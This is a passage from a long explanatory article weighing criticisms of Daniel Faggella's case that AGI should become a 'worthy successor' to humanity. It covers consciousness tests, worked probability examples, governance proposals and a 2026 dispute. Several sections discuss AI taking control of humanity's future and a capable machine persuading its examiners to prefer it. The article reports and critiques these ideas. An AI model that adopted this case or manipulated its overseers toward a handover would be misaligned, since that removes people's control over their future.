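# Criticisms of Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor" case, and his replies

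## What Faggella had proposed by 2024

Daniel Faggella uses "worthy successor" to mean a posthuman mind so capable and so morally valuable that one would want it, rather than humanity, to shape the future. He argues that building such a mind is the proper aim of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Critics object that this makes human extinction acceptable, that nobody could tell whether a successor was worthy, and that the proposal is hard to reconcile with his calls for international coordination. Some class him as a successionist, someone who holds that AI may or should replace humanity even if humans die out.

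Faggella is the founder and chief executive of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, which studies how banks, drug companies and retailers use AI. He also hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about AGI and what might follow humanity. In July 2024 he began a podcast series called "Worthy Successor". The first episode, *Nick Bostrom* (2024), is an interview with the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

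The idea is a little older than the series. David Wood and Calum Chace, who host the London Futurists podcast, heard Faggella speak at BGI24, a summit in Panama City on beneficial general intelligence, and then had him on their show. In *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*, they recommend his essay "A Worthy Successor - the purpose of AGI", whose title contains most of the thesis. A good early source for the reasoning is *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview that the technology podcaster John Koetsier recorded soon after the summit.

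### The argument

Faggella talks in images more than in premises. Laid out as premises, his case looks roughly like this:

1. What matters morally is conscious experience and the value that comes with it, whatever sort of being has it.
2. Humans have far more of this than the life that came before them, but nothing makes them the last stage.
3. Minds beyond the human could reach goods as far above ours as ours are above those of much simpler life.
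4. AGI might turn out to be a mind of that kind, or it might not.
5. So people should build AGI with the aim of making it one.

Faggella's case depends heavily on its opening premise, which some people he knows reject. He told Koetsier that one of them is his friend Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. As Faggella described it, Yampolskiy's view is that value continues only through his children and his own consciousness. A being as far above humans as humans are above earthworms would have no claim on anyone, however rich its experience, because it would not be human. Faggella said he disagreed but did not argue the point in that conversation. It is hard to see what further fact could settle the disagreement, since two people could agree on everything such a being would feel and still differ over whether those feelings give humans any reason to create it.

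*The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier, unsigned first-person essay on the site of Faggella's firm, Emerj, shows what he finds attractive about a future with superintelligence. (The title borrows from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.) Among several possible futures, the essay describes a conscious superintelligence that spreads through the galaxy and turns whole planets into computing material. If that intelligence were also almost unlimitedly blissful, the essay says, this might be among the best outcomes by utilitarian standards, which judge outcomes by the total well-being in them. The appeal of this scene depends on that bliss, and the essay acknowledges that all of its hopeful visions have "massive dystopian potential".

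Faggella uses natural history to support his claim that humans are not the last stage. He told Koetsier that humanity "bubbled up" from fish with legs, before that from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and before that from something like wriggling amino acids. The Emerj essay argues more starkly that humanity, like every species before it, will either go extinct or become something else, since no species stays unchanged forever.

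That is surely right over millions of years, but by itself it gives no reason to think that the change must come this century or that a machine must bring it. The essay bases its urgency on separate hypotheses that much of humanity will enhance its own cognition within 20 to 40 years and that superintelligence is reasonably likely before 2100. Someone could accept the essay's points about fish and eukaryotes but reject those forecasts, and so see no need to choose a successor now.

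Faggella extrapolates from past to future richness of experience, and his wording acknowledges this. A person experiences much more than an amino acid does, and "presumably" there is as much richness again above the human level. The earthworm is a better starting point for the scale, since an amino acid presumably experiences nothing. Even so, the comparison shows only that experience has grown richer along one line of descent, among animals with nervous systems. This makes minds above the human level plausible, but it doesn't show that a computer would have such a mind. Faggella appears to see this gap, since he suggests that working closer to the neurons, through brain-computer interfaces, may be part of how developers could make an AGI "in some degree conscious or sentient".

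Critics most often overlook Faggella's premise that power alone does not make an AI a worthy successor. He told Koetsier that a worthy successor will not come automatically, and that developers cannot take the first thing that "smells like strong AI", run it on an enormous number of chips and expect it to spread value into the galaxy.

### Flame, torch and potentia

Faggella conveys much of this in his talks through two images. The better known is the flame and the torch. In the full version, the flame is consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, and humanity is one torch that happens to be carrying it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that version from a September 2025 talk in New York, where Faggella asked whether humans are the best carrier for the flame and whether AI might take it much further. He contrasted "cosmic questions"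 with questions that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, an article for the trade publisher TechTarget about a podcast conversation with Faggella, contains an earlier version of his torch image. In it he speaks of keeping "the torch of life" alive, which he says would mean a posthuman intelligence able to populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions. Here the torch is what is worth saving, but by 2025 it had become the replaceable carrier of the flame. The later version is clearer but harder on humans, because it implies that they no longer matter once the flame has passed to something else. A critic could fairly reply that Faggella is assuming what he needs to show, that value can leave its carrier and be the same value afterward. Someone who thinks, as Yampolskiy reportedly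 does, that the value lies in these particular people and their descendants would reject the comparison to a flame.

The other image is "potentia", a Latin term Faggella takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who used it for the power with which each thing strives to persist in its own being. Faggella uses it for the whole range of powers by which living things persist and act, and he wants that range to expand. He told Koetsier that he would love to be part of a "grand blossoming" of potentia into the galaxy.

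Potentia adds a concern for growth that the flame metaphor lacks. Someone who cared only about keeping the flame burning might be content with a well-protected humanity, or even a well-protected population of earthworms. If the growth of new powers also matters, then standing still is a kind of loss. That seems to be the thought behind one of Faggella's posts on X, which *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes: "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". The essay lists the line among ideas that devalue humanity, and it is unflattering, but Faggella's complaint is about the "forever". A person could think present-day humans precious and still find it a poor outcome if nothing ever went beyond them.

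### What counts as worthy

Faggella has defined a worthy successor in more than one way, and the definitions are not quite equivalent. In the definition Sutner quotes, a worthy successor surpasses the whole human race in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". A 2025 version appears in the opening of WIRED's report on a symposium he held in San Francisco, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. In that version, the "moral aim" of advanced AI is to create a mind so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future course of life.

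The earlier wording describes what the successor is like. Capability, intelligence and survival come first, and moral value follows with the word "subsequently". Read strictly, this makes moral value a consequence of power. One would expect that from someone who thinks in terms of potentia, where greater powers to persist and act are themselves a large part of what is good.

The strict reading, that moral value follows from the three leading properties, has trouble with an AI that outthinks every human, survives every threat, copies itself across the galaxy and feels nothing. This AI has all three properties in abundance, so the strict reading counts it as worthy. It is then hard to say what Faggella is warning about when he insists that the first strong AI may not be worthy. The more charitable reading, which fits the Emerj essay's stress on consciousness and bliss, treats capability as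 necessary but not sufficient for worthiness, since a mind needs capability to carry value very far but could be powerful and still carry none.

The 2025 wording changes the subject from what the successor is to who should be in charge. It depends on a preference that people can have for different reasons. One person might gladly hand the future to a wise machine because its inner life would be magnificent, while another might do so because it would govern humans better than humans do, whether or not it felt anything. A machine that governed well but felt nothing could therefore satisfy the second person and not the first. The result also depends on who "you" are, since Yampolskiy, according to Faggella, would never have the preference, however good the candidate.

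Faggella has treated the definition of a worthy successor as an open question. He told Koetsier that people define it differently, and his notes to *Nick Bostrom* present the podcast as a way of asking "how we should define and create" such a successor. Two traits recur in what he said at this stage. One is consciousness, and the other is continued outward growth, the ability to keep going and to carry value to places humans cannot reach. Autopoiesis, a system's capacity to maintain itself and keep developing new powers, describes the second trait fairly well. In his view, a successor needs both, because growth without experience would fill the galaxy with activity that matters to nobody, and experience without growth would stay confined.

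### Three claims

Faggella's position contains at least three claims, which he holds with different degrees of confidence and under different conditions. Critics often treat it as a single proposal to replace people with something better.

**A successor could be better than humanity.** Faggella asserts this, qualified by the "presumably" already noted. The claim is only about what is possible. Someone could believe that minds of far greater moral worth are possible and still think that creating them would be reckless or is not our job.

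Faggella also asserts that humanity should aim for a worthy successor, but he attaches more conditions to this claim. With Koetsier, he placed himself on a matrix he uses to sort opinions about AGI. Its columns are three destinations: "preservation", in which nothing beyond humanity gets built; "progression", in which enhanced humans use strong AI mostly as a tool; and "ascension", in which intelligence goes on past us. Its rows are ways of getting there, from strict control, through international collaboration, to no regulation. Faggella chose collaborative ascension and called ascension "the great moral good". He added that it may make sense to stay in collaborative progression for a while, that he was not trying to rush, and that avoiding an arms race would take coordination and forethought.

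Faggella's "should" concerns the eventual outcome, not how soon anyone builds a successor. This separates him from those who would go as fast as possible and trust the result, though it is less reassuring to someone who objects to the outcome itself.

**Humans may disappear in the process.** Faggella presents this as a forecast. Sutner reports that he told TechTarget's podcast that once AGI exists, humanity will most likely fade out before too long, and that "I don't think we'll have much control". In 2025 he was blunter. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* relays his remark to WIRED that people at the big AI labs know AGI "is likely to end humanity" and keep quiet because their incentives do not let them talk about it. He told Koetsier that this was a tough pill, and guessed that many executives avoid the subject because they want to go to bed believing that their children will still be enjoying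 the family lake house in 25 years.

The forecast does not depend on the successor being worthy. A mindless or malicious AGI could also end humanity, and would probably do so less gently. Much of the practical force of Faggella's case seems to come from this forecast. If humans are going to fade anyway, the question is what replaces them, and a worthy successor is clearly better than an unworthy one. If people could instead keep AI as a tool for as long as they liked, the case for a successor would have to rest entirely on the goods it would bring into being, which is much more to ask people to accept.

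Faggella bases his forecast partly on the same natural history. He suspects that humans must "attenuate", his usual word for it, because everything before them has. But bacteria did not vanish when eukaryotes appeared, and there are still plenty of fish. The record of life shows fairly reliably that older forms lose influence over events, not that they die out. Faggella's own comparisons often support only this milder conclusion. He points out that goldfinches and roly-poly bugs do not get to set criminal law or reroute the sewers, and that humans would have about as much to contribute among planet-sized minds. Goldfinches still exist, however, and a handover, in which AI gains lasting control of humanity's future, need not involve extinction. Faggella's use of "attenuate" blurs this distinction.

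When Koetsier asked what he would choose for himself, Faggella said that merging with a greater intelligence was a "sparkling and lovely" vision, but one he did not currently find realistic. He thought the most people could hope for was charity. The successor might upload individual minds into something like a sugar cube of computing hardware and let them live through a trillion years of simulated bliss, perhaps six hours on Earth, until it found a more productive use for the cube. He would like the exit to be "a delightful bowing out". He hopes the successor would behave this way but offers no mechanism to ensure it. Neither wording of his definition makes good treatment of humans a condition of worthiness, although anyone deciding whether they would "gladly prefer" a successor would presumably want to know how it would treat humans.

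## Whether anyone could tell that a successor was worthy, the interviews of 2024 and 2025

Even if a worthier mind ought to inherit the future, someone would still have to identify it among machines that were clever and persuasive but might feel nothing. Faggella took up this problem early. Wood and Chace list criteria for judging whether a superintelligent AI is a worthy successor among the topics of their conversation with him. He then asked guests on his Worthy Successor series what such a mind would be like. His published episode notes give some guests' positions in a paragraph and others only in a title, and they omit his own answers on air. He came closest to addressing the difficulty in his interview with Koetsier.

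### Testing for consciousness

Faggella titled his interview with Martin Rees, the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". In Faggella's notes to the interview, humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of design, in which artificial minds build their own successors. On this view, losing the human species would be less tragic than squandering the chance of a far more diverse and potent future.

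The title makes stepping aside conditional on consciousness, but researchers have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious. Consciousness here means felt experience, as when a person tastes coffee or has a headache. Each of us directly knows only our own. We credit other people with it because they have brains like ours, behave as we do and describe similar experiences. A computer can provide some of this evidence without the rest. A language model, for example, can describe a headache very well, but it has no brain and learned to describe headaches from people who had them.

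Theories of consciousness do not settle the matter, because the same machine could be conscious according to one theory and not another. Global workspace theory holds that a mental content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, and software could in principle do that. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system, and its proponents conclude that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs.

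Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here’s How We Can Tell* reports that 19 neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists drew up a checklist of features that would count as signs of consciousness in an AI system. The checklist sensibly draws on several theories instead of relying on one, but it can't be more reliable than those theories, and a developer who has read it can build a system to match.

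The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed questioning the machine instead. Their AI Consciousness Test, or ACT, checks whether an AI readily grasps ideas that come easily to beings with an inner life, such as a mind surviving the death of its body. The examiners must first keep the AI away from human writing about consciousness, or it could repeat what it had read. Today's language models don't meet that condition because they learn from enormous quantities of human text.

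Udell and Schwitzgebel, in *This test for machine consciousness has an audience problem*, welcome the attempt but think few researchers would have "just the right kind of worry" to use the test. It helps only people who think the machine might be conscious and would accept its answers as the deciding evidence. A good interview won't persuade someone who believes that no computer could be conscious, and someone who already takes fluent talk as proof doesn't need the test.

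Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has since given a much broader assessment. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that neither experts nor anyone else can say whether future AI systems will be conscious or only mimic consciousness, and that society will not find out. If they are conscious, they will deserve rights, perhaps including the right to develop free of human control and against human interests. If they only mimic consciousness, people may sacrifice real human lives for things "as experientially blank as toasters".

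This is a philosopher's argument about the current evidence, and a breakthrough in the science of consciousness could overturn it. But it matters more for Faggella's proposal than for most others. A company deciding whether to let users delete a chatbot can accept the uncertainty and err on the side of kindness, but someone choosing a replacement for humanity because of its inner life has no obvious way to do that, since generosity to the machine may harm everyone else.

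Uncertainty also doesn't justify assuming that machines lack consciousness, as *Nobody ever checked*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues. It cites evidence from present systems, including their self-reports and what researchers call "functional emotions", and says this evidence is consistent with their being conscious, though nowhere decisive. That seems fair, but it is a weak claim, because the same evidence is also consistent with their not being conscious.

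### Playing the longest game

Developers might hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine would also be conscious, so that nobody would have to test for it. The views of Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher whom Faggella interviewed, make an interesting contrast with that hope. In *Joscha Bach*, Faggella gives Bach's ideal in a title, "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games", but does not set out the reasoning. Bach explained the phrase in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, *Transcript for Joscha Bach*.

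His example there is cancer. A tumour plays a shorter game than the body it lives in. It multiplies, does well for a while, and then usually dies with the patient, because it has wrecked the larger system on which it depended. Bach would like people to build agents that do the opposite and "play the longest possible games", which he describes as holding off entropy for as long as possible "by doing interesting stuff". (Entropy is, roughly, the tendency of ordered things to run down.)

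This is close to the outward growth that Faggella wants from a successor, and it has the practical advantage of being partly measurable. Observers could check whether a system plans far ahead, repairs itself and avoids destroying what it relies on. None of these checks would show whether it felt anything. A system can also seek novelty without enjoying it, although the word "interesting" could imply experience if things can be interesting only to somebody.

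Bach himself has allowed for such a gap. In remarks that *Joscha Bach on synthetic intelligence annotated* reproduces, he calls it conceivable that a machine will never need consciousness like ours, because it could "brute force the same thing" in other ways. He points out that signals between neurons take hundreds of milliseconds to cross the neocortex. If consciousness is partly a way to cope with slow hardware, fast hardware might manage without it. The annotator notes that Bach later describes the function of consciousness differently, so these remarks shouldn't be taken as his settled theory. Still, the possibility is a problem for Faggella. If some routes to great capability skip experience, competition among developers will favour the cheapest route, whether or not it produces experience.

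### An illustration of false passes

Suppose researchers do develop a fairly good test for consciousness. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them. Out of 1,000 candidate systems, 10% are conscious. The test passes 90% of the conscious systems and mistakenly passes 20% of the unconscious ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
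| Unconscious | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All systems | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 systems that pass are conscious, or one in three. This surprises people who take "passes 90% of conscious systems" to mean that a system which passes is 90% likely to be conscious. Unconscious systems are so much more numerous that even a modest error rate among them produces more false passes than genuine ones. A failure is far more informative to the examiners, since only 10 of the 730 systems that fail are conscious.

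The result depends heavily on the starting share. If half of the candidates were conscious, about 82% of those that passed would be conscious. If 1% were, the figure would fall to about 4%. Nobody knows the real share or the test's error rates. To measure how often a test wrongly passes an unconscious machine, researchers would need machines they already knew to be unconscious, and they could identify those only with a test they already trusted. Doctors avoid this problem with most diseases because they can eventually confirm a diagnosis by operating or waiting, but researchers have no equivalent way to confirm whether a machine is conscious.

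A medical test can be useful even if only one in three positive results is correct, because a clinic can retest everyone who tests positive. A second test with the same error rates, but independent errors, would raise the share of correct positives to about 69%, and a third would raise it to about 91%. But tests of machine consciousness would probably not make independent errors. A system that passes the first test by imitating human talk about feelings has a good chance of passing the next one in the same way.

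People who permanently gave control of the future to one of the 270 would face a two-in-three chance that it felt nothing, and they could not take control back after a second look. Developers would also keep adjusting their systems until one passed, rather than choosing at random. If the errors were independent, a developer with ten unconscious candidates and no conscious one would still have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one pass.

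Faggella could reply by appealing to his forecast that humans will probably fade out once AGI exists. If some machine is going to take over anyway, people can only choose it with the test or without it, and the test raises the odds of a conscious successor from one in ten to one in three. This argument works only for those who accept the forecast, because anyone who thinks that people could decline to hand over control has a better option than either.

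Anders Sandberg's episode suggests another way to improve the odds in the illustration. In *Anders Sandberg*, Faggella gives the theme of the interview with Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist at the Mimir Center for Long-Term Futures Research, as "Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value". The phrase points to a wide variety of minds and values, though Faggella gives no argument for one in his notes. Whatever Sandberg meant by it, if all 270 systems that passed had a share in the future, 90 of them would be conscious, and no single mistake would leave the universe without experience. But the other 180 would have to leave them room, and an unconscious system might well spread faster because it devoted no resources to experience.

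Even a correct pass would apply only to the system tested. Faggella wants a successor that keeps developing new powers, and his notes on Rees describe a future in which artificial minds build further minds. If the tested system's descendants dropped consciousness centuries later as a waste of computing power, humans would be unable to object.

### Values beyond human understanding

Even a perfect consciousness detector would not fully settle whether a successor was worthy, since a conscious machine might be miserable or cruel. Worthiness in Faggella's sense requires goods far above human ones, and humans would have to judge those goods. He told Koetsier that the minds he imagines would surpass ours a billion times over in speed, creativity, qualia (the felt qualities of experience) and much that humans cannot imagine. He said that even the simulated bliss he hopes such minds might grant us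 would run in directions "we have no words for".

That makes the examiner's job very hard. Faggella compares humans alongside a successor to goldfinches, which have no say over criminal law. Goldfinches also couldn't tell which of two legal codes was better. If the gap between humans and a successor is as large as he says, his comparison gives as much reason to doubt that humans could judge a successor before the handover as to doubt that they could contribute afterward.

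The goldfinch may be too pessimistic a model. A child can often tell which of two teachers is patient and honest without following the lesson, and people could likewise look for honesty in a machine, or for decent treatment of weaker beings. These signs would be useful evidence that the machine was good by standards humans already hold. But a merely decent machine might show all of them, so people could not tell from them whether it had reached the higher goods that were supposed to justify giving it the future.

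The writer David Shapiro pressed the question of the judge in November 2026. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, asks who decides that machines are superior, and by what standard or authority. He suggests that humanity might turn out to be the better judge of worthiness, since even flawed humans try to protect many other forms of life, while machines might be indifferent to it. The part about machines is speculation. Shapiro is on firmer ground in refusing to let capability settle who gets to judge. (He also denies that superiority would entitle machines to take over, which is a separate objection.)

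A very capable candidate could also influence its examiners. In a comment on *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong essay against successionism, one reader asks why people who expect to change their view after 50 years of contact with future AIs, and who trust that change, don't adopt the new view now. The reader adds the condition that the AIs have not tricked or addicted them. Faggella's 2025 definition depends on whether you would "gladly prefer" that the successor determine the future. A machine much better than humans at persuasion could produce that preference whether or not it deserved it, and the people it persuaded would feel exactly as they would if they had judged well.

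Joe Carlsmith's view of succession avoids some of this problem. Carlsmith, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, spoke to Faggella in a personal capacity in November 2025. Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith* presents Carlsmith's idea of a successor as a wiser civilisation, with AI as a set of tools that help people become clearer thinkers and better philosophers. People could then improve their judgment gradually, notice mistakes and back out of them, without having to certify a finished machine on one decisive day.

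Of the four guests' ideas, this one deals best with the problem of irreversible choices, but it doesn't remove the problem of influence. Someone who relies on an AI to think more clearly about AI needs a way to tell whether it has clarified or distorted their thinking, and they can't rely on the AI's own assurances for that. The idea also changes what Faggella was asking for, since a wiser civilisation might or might not decide to build a posthuman mind.

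### Faggella's call for more work

Faggella told Koetsier that he was in no rush and that "we need a lot more work to be done". Together with his warning about the first strong AI, this suggests an answer to the doubts above, that people should do the research before they build. But he was talking about the dangers of speed, not replying to a critic who had asked how anyone would recognise consciousness. Nor could he have been replying to Shapiro's essay, which appeared more than two years later.

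"Do more work first" is a sensible response to ignorance. Faggella had a good example of why it matters in Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning whom he had interviewed. Bengio had dismissed AI risk in one of Faggella's polls some eight or nine years earlier. By Faggella's account, Bengio later explained that the systems he was building had seemed too stupid to become dangerous, and that he had resisted the thought that his life's work might help end humanity. If one of the field's most respected researchers could misjudge his own technology for such reasons, a company with a successor to launch could easily do the same.

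Faggella did not say how sure people must be that a machine is conscious, or how sure that its values are good, before they hand over anything they can't take back. Researchers would need such a standard to know when they had succeeded. If Schwitzgebel is right, they may never reach it. Faggella would then have to choose between waiting indefinitely, which keeps humanity in charge but gives up the ascent he calls the great moral good, and going ahead on a guess. He may also have thought there was little time for the research. When Koetsier looked forward to seeing how things develop over the next 5 to 30 years, Faggella answered that "we may only have two or three".

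## Whether he can seek a successor and also call for restraint, 2024 to 2026

If only two or three years remain to work out what a good successor would be, the obvious remedy is to take longer, and Faggella wants governments to cooperate to make that possible. People who call for restraint on AI usually fear that it will replace humanity, but he hopes it will lead to something better than humanity and expects people to fade out afterward. So it is fair to ask why he would want to slow AI development.

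No named critic seems to have raised this objection with him in print, so it is a tension readers may notice rather than a documented dispute. But he has said enough about governance for readers to work out how he could answer it.

### Separating the goal from the method

Faggella's Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, the three-by-three grid on which he placed himself for Koetsier, has two dimensions: the future a person wants and the method for getting there. Seeking a successor and calling for restraint seem to conflict if opinions about AI are instead placed on a single line from less and slower to more and faster. Wood and Chace, whose discussion with him London Futurists released in March 2024, liked the grid because people who hear only about "accelerationists" and "doomers" miss most of the available positions.

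Faggella's square on the grid is collaborative ascension, in which intelligence eventually goes beyond humans and nations cooperate on how. He shares the goal of posthuman intelligence with enthusiasts who oppose all regulation, and the method of international cooperation with people who want a treaty to keep AI a tool forever. The grid makes it easier to understand how he combines the two, but it doesn't give a reason to do so.

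Faggella complained to WIRED that people at the big AI labs keep quiet about expecting AGI to end humanity. Someone who mainly wanted the labs to hurry would have little reason to make that complaint. He is still easy to mistake for an accelerationist, and WIRED's report on his 2025 San Francisco symposium opened with his hope for a worthy successor.

The complaint fits his idea of a "political singularity". London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor* describes this as the point when the general public realises that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and if so, under what conditions. The part about conditions leaves room for Faggella's collaborative route. But even if he persuades the public that the question matters, they could answer no, and people who had just heard that AGI would probably end humanity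 might well do so.

### What he has asked governments to do

Faggella's fullest proposal, the essay *The International Governance of AI*, is older than his podcast, The Trajectory. In it, he describes Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion in OpenAI as the start of an open contest over who should build superintelligence. He was still sending listeners to the essay years later, through a link in the notes to *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination* (2024), an interview with Stephen Ibaraki, founder of the United Nations' AI for Good initiative.

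The essay starts from psychological egoism, the theory that people always act in their own interest, and concludes that nations will race for AGI and brain enhancement unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to prevent it. Such a race could lead to a war that kills everyone. Faggella, who summarizes his view as "We unite or we fight," thinks humanity may be able to slow and perhaps guide the evolution of intelligence, but can't stop it.

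He therefore wants a global body with two jobs, which he calls steering and transparency. To steer, it would maintain an up-to-date map of possible futures, marking the ones people want to approach or avoid. This would need the support of the global public as well as national leaders. For transparency, it would set standards for lawful development, and detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and "foolhardy" projects. Nations would agree first on distant goals, then on scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years, then for the next 20 to 60, and only then on the policies needed now.

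In his companion essay for Emerj, Faggella writes that inspectors could hardly enforce the rules by reading the code on every computer in the world, so they would have to find observable signs that a company or country was doing a certain kind of research. They would use these signs to try to stop rogue groups from releasing strong AI, or brain enhancements that the international body had judged "unsafe for now".

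The words "for now" matter because the body would also direct the world's research toward whatever posthuman transition its members had agreed on. It would forbid some work in order to reach that transition more safely, which is a different purpose from keeping AI below the human level.

In the Emerj essay, Faggella calls the whole scheme "unreasonably optimistic to hope for". In the governance essay, he says that agreement on good futures is probably impossible, that technology may move faster than any bureaucracy, and that nations might not unite without first fighting a war. He was also assuming that super-powerful AI would become viable around 2040 to 2060. A process that begins with humanity's ultimate values might just fit that schedule, but it does not fit the two or three years he mentioned to Koetsier in 2024. Anyone who takes that shorter estimate seriously would probably have to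 put restraining development before discussing ultimate values.

### An illustration of racing and delay

An example with invented numbers can help show whether restraint is consistent with wanting a successor. Suppose an unworthy successor is worth 0, permanent human rule 10, and a worthy successor 100. If racing produces a worthy successor with probability *p* and an unworthy one otherwise, its expected value is 100 × *p*. Racing is then better than permanent human rule whenever *p* is above 10%.

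Faggella talks of minds that surpass ours a billion times over, so he may find 100 much too low. If a worthy successor is worth 1,000,000, the threshold falls to 10 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.001%. A developer with a 1 in 50,000 chance of building one could then justify racing rather than keeping humans in charge forever. At that valuation, the worth of a human future gives Faggella almost no reason for restraint.

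He needs a different reason, which is that delay improves the odds. Suppose racing has a 20% chance of producing a worthy successor and a careful delay raises this to 40%, but the delay might never end because the institutions that enforce it become permanent.

| | Worthy successor worth 100 | Worthy successor worth 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent human rule | 10 | 10 |
| Race, 20% chance of a worthy successor | 20 | 200,000 |
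| Delay that certainly ends, then a 40% chance | 40 | 400,000 |
| Delay with a 60% chance of becoming permanent | 22 | 160,006 |

If the delay is certain to end, it is worth twice as much as racing at either valuation. The value placed on a successor cancels out of the comparison, so only the odds matter. Someone can therefore consistently want a successor very much and also want to wait. People who value a worthy successor enormously also have the most to lose from a botched attempt.

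On this way of counting, if the successor's civilisation would last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses only one part in 100 million of it. A tiny improvement in the odds of a worthy successor would make up for that.

A delay that might never end is much harder for Faggella to accept. If a worthy successor is valued at 100, such a delay still narrowly beats racing, 22 to 20, because a lasting human future also has some value. If a successor is valued at 1,000,000, the value of a human future is negligible by comparison, and delay loses. People who value a successor more should therefore accept less risk of a permanent delay. With these odds, someone who values it at 100 should accept delay as long as the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 67%. For someone who values it at 1,000,000, the limit is about 50%.

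### Whether delay would improve the odds

Faggella has some good grounds for thinking that restraint would improve the chances of a worthy successor. A delay would give researchers time to study machine consciousness, and coordination would lower the risk of a war that left no successor. He also told Sutner's podcast that, although people won't have much control once AGI exists, they could perhaps try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out". If people will lose most of their influence when AGI arrives, they have to take any precautions before then.

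But a delay helps only if people learn something useful during it. If Schwitzgebel is right that society will not find out which machines are conscious, developers may still be guessing about machine experience after a 20-year delay. They could still learn other useful things, such as how to make a machine honest.

In his essay, Faggella acknowledges as a challenge to his plan that ungoverned development, and the conflict it caused, might create "a vastly more capable and powerful AI" that was much better at surviving, learning and populating the galaxy. He adds that nobody can tell which paths would lead to more or less suffering. This is close to conceding that a race might produce the better successor, at least if "better" means more capable.

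How much the concession damages his case depends on what makes a successor worthy. If moral value follows from capability and the ability to survive, as a strict reading of Faggella's early definition implies, the winner of a brutal contest could be the worthiest candidate. Restraint would then matter mostly as a way to avoid a war that killed everyone before anything worthy existed. If worthiness also requires rich conscious experience, a race looks like a poor way to produce a worthy successor, since an unfeeling machine can win. His call for restraint makes much more sense on the second view, which is some reason to think he holds it.

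### Allies who want humans to stay in charge

Even if his position is consistent, Faggella needs partners, and many of the likely ones want humans to keep control permanently. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on AGI governance, and in December 2024 it released an interview with Andrea Miotti called "A Human-First AI Future". Two weeks later it released "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race", with Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture. Faggella's notes to "The Lynchpin Factors to Achieving AGI Governance", an interview with the MIT professor Max Tegmark, link to a framework called "Keep the Future Human".

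All of them could probably agree with Faggella that racing is dangerous. In The Trajectory's *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues that a technology that gives people new power starts a race to exploit it, and that such races tend to end badly without coordination. People can accept this argument without taking a view on posthuman minds. Disagreement is more likely over what AGI governance should try to do, another question Faggella raises throughout the series.

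Two proposals from the summer of 2026 differ in this way. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* for a ban on the grounds that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti runs the campaign group ControlAI, which describes the ban as the way for countries to stay in control. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, assumes superintelligence will arrive and wants to delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would do this by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI labs and spreading power across more companies and countries, so that the world is ready when superintelligence arrives.

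Faggella could support the delay to 2040 with few reservations, because it has an end date and includes demands for transparency close to his own. A ban meant to keep countries in control would fit his position less well, unless he could treat it as a pause.

An agreement that humans must always keep control of AI would be difficult for Faggella to accept, because "always" would rule out a handover to a worthy successor. He might still welcome its rules on inspection and disclosure, as he has wanted that kind of transparency since his governance essay.

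He might sign such an agreement anyway, since he is willing to stay in collaborative progression for a while. He could accept the terms for now and hope to renegotiate later. His partners would then have reason to distrust him, because they would intend the settlement to be permanent and he would see it as a stage. He would have reason to distrust them too, because he thinks all people act in their own interest, and these governments would be voting on whether to give up power. According to Emerj's essay, weaker countries may favour slower development so that stronger ones do not leave them behind. They would still have that motive after a machine passed a test of worthiness.

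An agreement could instead state what would end the restraint. Negotiators would then need a standard for recognising a worthy successor, which nobody has, and many governments would refuse to sign a document that provided for replacing the people they govern. More governments would sign if negotiators left the clause out, but the pause would then be more likely to become permanent. That risk could make racing the better choice for someone who values a successor as highly as Faggella seems to.

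## Whether the view makes human extinction acceptable, the dispute of 2026

Valuing a successor so highly assumes that its worth could make up for the loss of humanity. Even if people could recognise a worthy successor and had all the time they needed to build one, they would still have to decide whether its being better than them was a reason to let it take their place. The critics of 2026 mostly disputed that it was, starting with Sigal Samuel, whose article for Vox on 28 May opens at one of Faggella's events.

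### The New York symposium

Faggella organised the event, an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. According to Samuel, the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US government policy on AI. The organisers let her attend on condition that she name only the keynote speakers.

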